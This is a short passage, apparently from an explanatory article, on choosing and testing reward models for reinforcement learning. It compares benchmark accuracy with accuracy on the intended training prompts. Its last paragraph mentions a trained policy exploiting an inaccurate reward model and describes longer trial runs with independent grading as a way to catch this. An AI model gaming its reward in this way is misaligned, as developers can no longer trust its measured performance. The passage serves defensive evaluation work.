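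| Filtering with a fixed threshold | Accuracy on single answers labelled acceptable or unacceptable | Needs labels that comparisons don't supply |

For reinforcement learning, the test prompts matter as well as the measure. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted the trained policy's performance much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Developers could use a public benchmark to discard clearly bad reward models, then compare the rest on new answers to the prompts they plan to use in training.

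A trial run is the most direct test, but a very short one favours reward models with high variance, including inaccurate ones that the policy will later exploit. The run therefore needs to last long enough for any decline in answer quality to appear, and something other than the reward model has to grade the answers.
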